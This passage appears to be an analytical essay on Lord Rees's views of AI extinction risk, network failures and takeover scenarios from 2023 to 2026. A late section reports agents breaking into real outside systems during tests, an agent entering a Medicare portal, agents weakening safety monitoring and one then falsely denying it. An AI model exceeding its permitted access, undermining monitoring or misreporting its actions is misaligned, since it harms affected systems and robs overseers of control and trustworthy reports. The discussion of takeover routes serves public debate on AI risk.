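Nature took the critics' view in a June 2023 editorial, which told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks". Price and Matthew Connelly, a historian who was then CSER's director, replied on 22 July in *Nature and the Machines* (2023). They called it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once, and argued that the two kinds of risk are connected. For example, if algorithms that keep people addicted to their devices are contributing to a mental health crisis, that crisis will make every other threat harder to deal with. They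 also argued that Nature could not possibly have the expertise to rule out a danger that some leading AI scientists took seriously.

Their first answer is right but incomplete, because attention and money are limited, as Price conceded in October. Aitken and Luccioni offered no evidence in these remarks that concern about extinction had reduced the effort to address present harms. The Mail's print story did not include Rees's comment, which slightly supports the critics.

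Price and Connelly also thanked Rees for comments on their reply. Two days after the reply's date, he made a remark in the Lords about scaremongering that sounded rather like Nature but lacked the certainty they objected to.

### How breakdown could help a takeover

Rees presented network failure and takeover as rival worries, but Bales argues that one can make the other more likely. In his account, AI causes several harms at once, including cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment, accidents in critical infrastructure and concentrated wealth, which together weaken a society's ability to respond to anything else. Inequality causes unrest, constant emergencies exhaust institutions, rich people can shield themselves and so have less reason to act, and disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong.

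Bales thinks an AI takeover would be more plausible in such a society than in a healthy one. Governments and companies might already have handed most important decisions to AI, so a system would need less ability and less ambition to seize the rest. People would also be slower to recognise the danger and agree on a response. He describes two other routes to existential catastrophe, neither of which requires everyone to die. A few people could gain lasting, extreme power, or humans could gradually lose control without any AI setting out to take it.

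This partly answers Cristianini's demand for a path from familiar harms to the end of humanity. Bales says himself that it is speculative, and he deliberately concentrates on cases where the harms make each other worse. Disasters can also prompt repairs. NATS changed its software after August 2023, and Bales accepts that dramatic accidents might encourage careful regulation of AI. A long electricity grid failure would also shut down many data centres on which a hostile AI would depend. Bales's argument fits a slow weakening of institutions better than the sudden collapse that Rees usually described.

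### Signing while doubting a takeover

Rees could sign the Statement on AI Risk and doubt a takeover without contradicting himself. He told Undark in 2018 that the human species was "most unlikely" to be wiped out, which still leaves it possible, and extinction could conceivably happen without a takeover. In the Bath lecture he discussed the physicist Freeman Dyson's idea that children might one day design new organisms as routinely as Dyson's generation played with chemistry sets. If that happened, Rees warned, "our ecology (and even our species)" might not long survive unscathed. An AI that helped somebody make a sufficiently lethal virus could threaten everyone without having any aims of its own. Rees did not give this as his reason for signing when he spoke to the Mail or the Lords, so this example shows only that the two positions are compatible.

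Rees can easily be consistent because he gave no probability of extinction. If he put it as low as one in a billion, he would have to base his case almost entirely on future generations.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier signed the same statement, then wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* on 1 June 2023 that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had taken the statement to mean that AI, like pandemics and nuclear weapons, was a danger "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". He admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction", and decided that he should learn not to sign group statements.

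Schneier's worries were otherwise close to Rees's. He feared AI and robots partly because they act directly on the physical world and partly because of "class breaks", flaws that let an attacker defeat every system of the same type at once. The two flight-planning computers at Swanwick had a similar weakness, although nobody attacked them. But Schneier rejected the risk that the statement was meant to help reduce, while Rees told the Mail only that he worried more about something else.

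## What Rees has said since, and how events bear on it, 2024 to 2026

In March 2024, ten months after Rees signed the extinction statement, the Lord Speaker, Lord McFall, asked him whether humanity might not survive the century. Rees expected "a bumpy ride" but thought that "we will still be there", according to the transcript in UK Parliament's *Astronomer Royal Lord Rees of Ludlow* (2024). He said one could imagine scenarios that wipe everything out, but he did not expect one. That agrees with what he told Undark in 2018.

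### Viruses first

Rees worried most about engineered viruses. He feared that somebody would use gain-of-function techniques to make a virus more virulent or easier to transmit, and that it would be released by accident or on purpose. He thought the only adequate protection was "more intrusive surveillance" than people accept now. He told McFall that the biggest problems are those that have global consequences, for which "even a tiny, tiny probability is too much", and are also very hard to regulate.

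This is close to Price's principle that the worst dangers deserve attention even when they are unlikely. Rees applied it to viruses but not to an AI takeover, which would also have global consequences. He only repeated that a takeover worried him less than bugs in networks that nobody fully understands. He now had the air traffic failure of August 2023 as an example of such a bug, and called it a "mini version".

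He also raised a danger he had not mentioned in his comment to the Mail or his 2023 speech. If governments automate the command and control of nuclear weapons, he said, people may trust the system too much, and no chance of error is tolerable with such weapons. He added that weapons outside direct human control could act so fast that a third world war "could be over in a day". A malfunction in such a system could kill far more people than a grid failure. This danger answers Cristianini's demand for a specific path to mass death better than anything Rees offered in 2023, though Rees did not say that it would end the species.

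Rees went a little further on regulation than he had in 2023, when he asked how Britain could help set up an enforceable global system for AI. He now wanted an international body for AI, comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency and the World Health Organisation. He said again that the large AI companies' dominance makes them hard to regulate, but he did not explain how the body would make them comply.

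### Hype and levelling off

That November the research technology company Digital Science published a short video interview with Rees. According to Kundu's summary in *TL;DR Shorts*, Rees thought AI was overhyped and that people should worry about things going wrong rather than about a superintelligence taking over. He also expected progress in AI to level off, as progress in spaceflight had.

Rees had made the same comparison when speaking to Fridman in 2022, but about technology in general. Applying it to AI was new, and so far his forecast that progress would level off has done badly. In September 2026 a group of leading mathematicians wrote that the best models of OpenAI and Anthropic had gone in three months from "around the level of a strong student" to solving open research questions. Progress could still level off, but this is one of the few reasons Rees has given for doubting that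 superintelligence is near, and two years of evidence have weakened it. His argument about networks is unaffected, because people can come to depend on a system whether or not it keeps improving.

Rees sounded even more doubtful on Keen On America. The show notes are undated, but they describe the previous day's guest, Geoffrey Hinton, as a Nobel laureate, so the episode came out after the prize was announced in October 2024. Rees was "very skeptical" of takeover scenarios, a stronger phrase than any he had used in 2023. But he thought the prospect of a catastrophe from any cause in the next 10 or 20 years was "perhaps higher than it's ever been". According to the notes, he most feared biological threats and network collapse.

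### The speech of June 2026

Rees spoke about AI in the Lords again on 4 June 2026, in a committee debate on regulation. He repeated his 2023 remarks about social media, takeover and cascading network failures almost word for word (*Lord Rees of Ludlow debates involving the Department for Business and Trade*, 2026).

In 2023 Rees had said of the headlines about extinction that "this may be scaremongering". He now named Hinton as one of the experts who speak of human extinction and said "this may be an exaggeration". The new wording is slightly milder because it doesn't suggest a wish to frighten people, and an exaggerated risk can still be real. He again did not mention that he and Hinton had signed the same sentence about the risk of extinction.

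He now said that networks could fail through sabotage as well as breakdown, and repeated that engineered viruses and cyber crime are harder to control than atomic bombs. He seems to have meant a catastrophe that spread from such causes when he spoke of "the biggest scare we face in coming decades". He was more cheerful about jobs than he had been in 2023. He welcomed machines supplementing or even replacing people in white-collar work, and left out his plan to tax and redistribute the gains. The omission may mean little, since the speech was short.

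### The appeal to the Royal Society

Three months later, on 16 September, 42 mathematicians wrote to Paul Nurse, president of the Royal Society, which Rees had once led. The mathematicians, all fellows or foreign members of the society, expressed "extreme concern" about the pace of AI development and urged Nurse to declare an emergency, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI 'emergency'* (2026). The week before, staff at AI companies had warned publicly that the technology might kill everyone within a decade.

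The Oxford mathematician Ben Green explained the letter's purpose on the blog of his colleague Terence Tao. In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, Green (2026) wrote that people often ask whether talk of existential risk is just hype from the companies, and that mathematicians could see the speed of development for themselves. The signatories stated in the *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* that none of them had any significant involvement with AI companies. Tao supported the letter but could not sign it because he had worked with the industry. Green's argument is a fair reply to anyone who, like Rees in 2024, puts much of the alarm down to hype. But mathematicians' expertise lets them judge how good the models are at mathematics, not whether a very capable model would turn on people.

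Another 500 mathematicians endorsed the letter. On 29 October about 300 people attended a conference on mathematics and AI at the society's London headquarters, and 700 more took part online. Luckhurst (2026), in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*, doubted that the signatories had wanted a conference.

It is not clear whether Rees replied to the appeal. He would have been an unusual signatory, since the 42 wrote as mathematicians and he is a cosmologist who told McFall that taking a mathematics degree had been a mistake. It is also unclear whether he signed the Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. He did not mention that statement in his June speech, and his old doubts about enforcing worldwide bans would have given him a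 reason not to sign.

### Three network failures

Since 2024 there have been several failures of the kind Rees worries about, some of them much larger than the one at Swanwick.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The update made the program look for a 21st item of data where it had only 20, and CrowdStrike's checks had missed the mismatch. Airlines, hospitals and banks lost the use of computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers crashed each time they restarted and could not download a correction, so staff had to repair them one by one. About 99 per cent were working again after ten days. Rees had warned of just such a hidden bug that is slow to fix. But fewer than 1 per cent of the world's Windows computers crashed, and computers running other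 operating systems kept working.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 is a better test, because electricity is the service Rees mentions most. Voltage on the Spanish grid rose too high, and power stations disconnected to prevent damage. Each disconnection pushed the voltage higher and caused more stations to disconnect. Within seconds, nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal had lost power. Investigators found no cyberattack. Operators restored the Portuguese transmission grid in about 12 hours and the Spanish one in about 16. Several people died, some from generator fumes, but public order held.

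That was a cascading failure, but it ended well before the two or three days after which Rees expects society to collapse, so it does not refute his claim about a longer blackout. Engineers restarted the grids of two countries in less than a day after an almost total shutdown. However, Spain drew power from France and Morocco to restart its lines, and that help would not be available in a global failure.

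AI caused neither event. Its role in the outages of November 2026 is less clear. Between 11 and 17 November, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. The Associated Press (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up*, reported that the government and the companies had found no sign of a cyberattack or of a link between the failures. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage. The director of national intelligence blamed the National Security Agency's failure on urgent patching, and organisations are now hurrying to patch because AI has found so many flaws in their software. In *AI #195*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows AI week by week, also blamed some of that week's incidents on rushed patches, and others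 on systems overloaded by AI.

Rees had expected AI to endanger networks by running them badly or by helping attackers. In the National Security Agency case, AI seems to have endangered them by helping defenders, who then had to change their systems faster than they safely could. None of the three episodes led to societal breakdown.

### Agents that broke out of their tests

The events of 2026 most directly relevant to takeover involve AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Its staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their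 surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that the models had tried to hide what they had done.

OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, according to Fortune. One of its agents got into an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September. ABC News reported two further cases in which OpenAI agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of those agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

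These incidents show that agents already get past limits their makers thought were secure, and that the makers can take weeks to notice. They do not show an AI trying to gain or keep power. In the Anthropic cases, the models were doing what testers had asked, but in the wrong place. The software developer Armin Ronacher (2026), in *P(doom)*, considered such agents a nuisance that people can switch off once they find them, and thought the world was nowhere near an agent that copies itself to other machines to survive. He was more troubled that the companies seemed unaware of what their own systems were doing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, wrote that the damage as of late October had been limited because most of the important hacks were the work of people testing defences, but he did not expect that to last.

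The incidents pose a different problem for Rees, who has always contrasted breakdown with takeover, as if a system either fails or outsmarts people. An agent that breaks into a public database because it pursues its task too aggressively has neither malfunctioned as the Swanwick software did nor seized control. If such an agent disabled a power grid, the loss of human control, which Rees ranks as the lesser concern, would have caused the societal breakdown he fears.

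### Hinton's odds and Gowers's doubts

Hinton, whom Rees named in June, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. The commentator Andrew Doyle says this estimate covers the next thirty years. Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", as quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

The two men may be closer than Rees's remark suggests. Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent means that he also thinks humanity will probably survive, which is all that Rees told McFall. Rees has not given a number in any of these statements, so it is unclear how much he thinks Hinton exaggerates. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Axios also cites, found that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. That doesn't settle their disagreement, since both are talking about systems that do not exist yet.

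The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medallist, started out with views much closer to Rees's. Until recently he worried more about climate change than about AI. In January 2025 he argued against Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on extinction by AI, that a machine would need wants of its own before it could want to kill everyone. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, an essay of 16 October, Gowers (2026) wrote that his old objections were among the first that come to mind, and that people who have studied the subject have long had replies to them.

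Gowers wrote that he was "far too uncertain" to persuade anyone of a particular position. He said he had joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he did not know how worried he ought to be. He thought the work would be worth doing if it lowered the probability of extinction by even 0.1 percentage points.

Gowers asked readers who dismiss the risk for the obvious reasons to learn the replies to those reasons and answer them. Rees has not done this in public. He calls an AI takeover science fiction, which only labels the idea. He also says that progress tends to level off, but someone who fears superintelligence could accept that forecast in general and still doubt that progress will level off in time.
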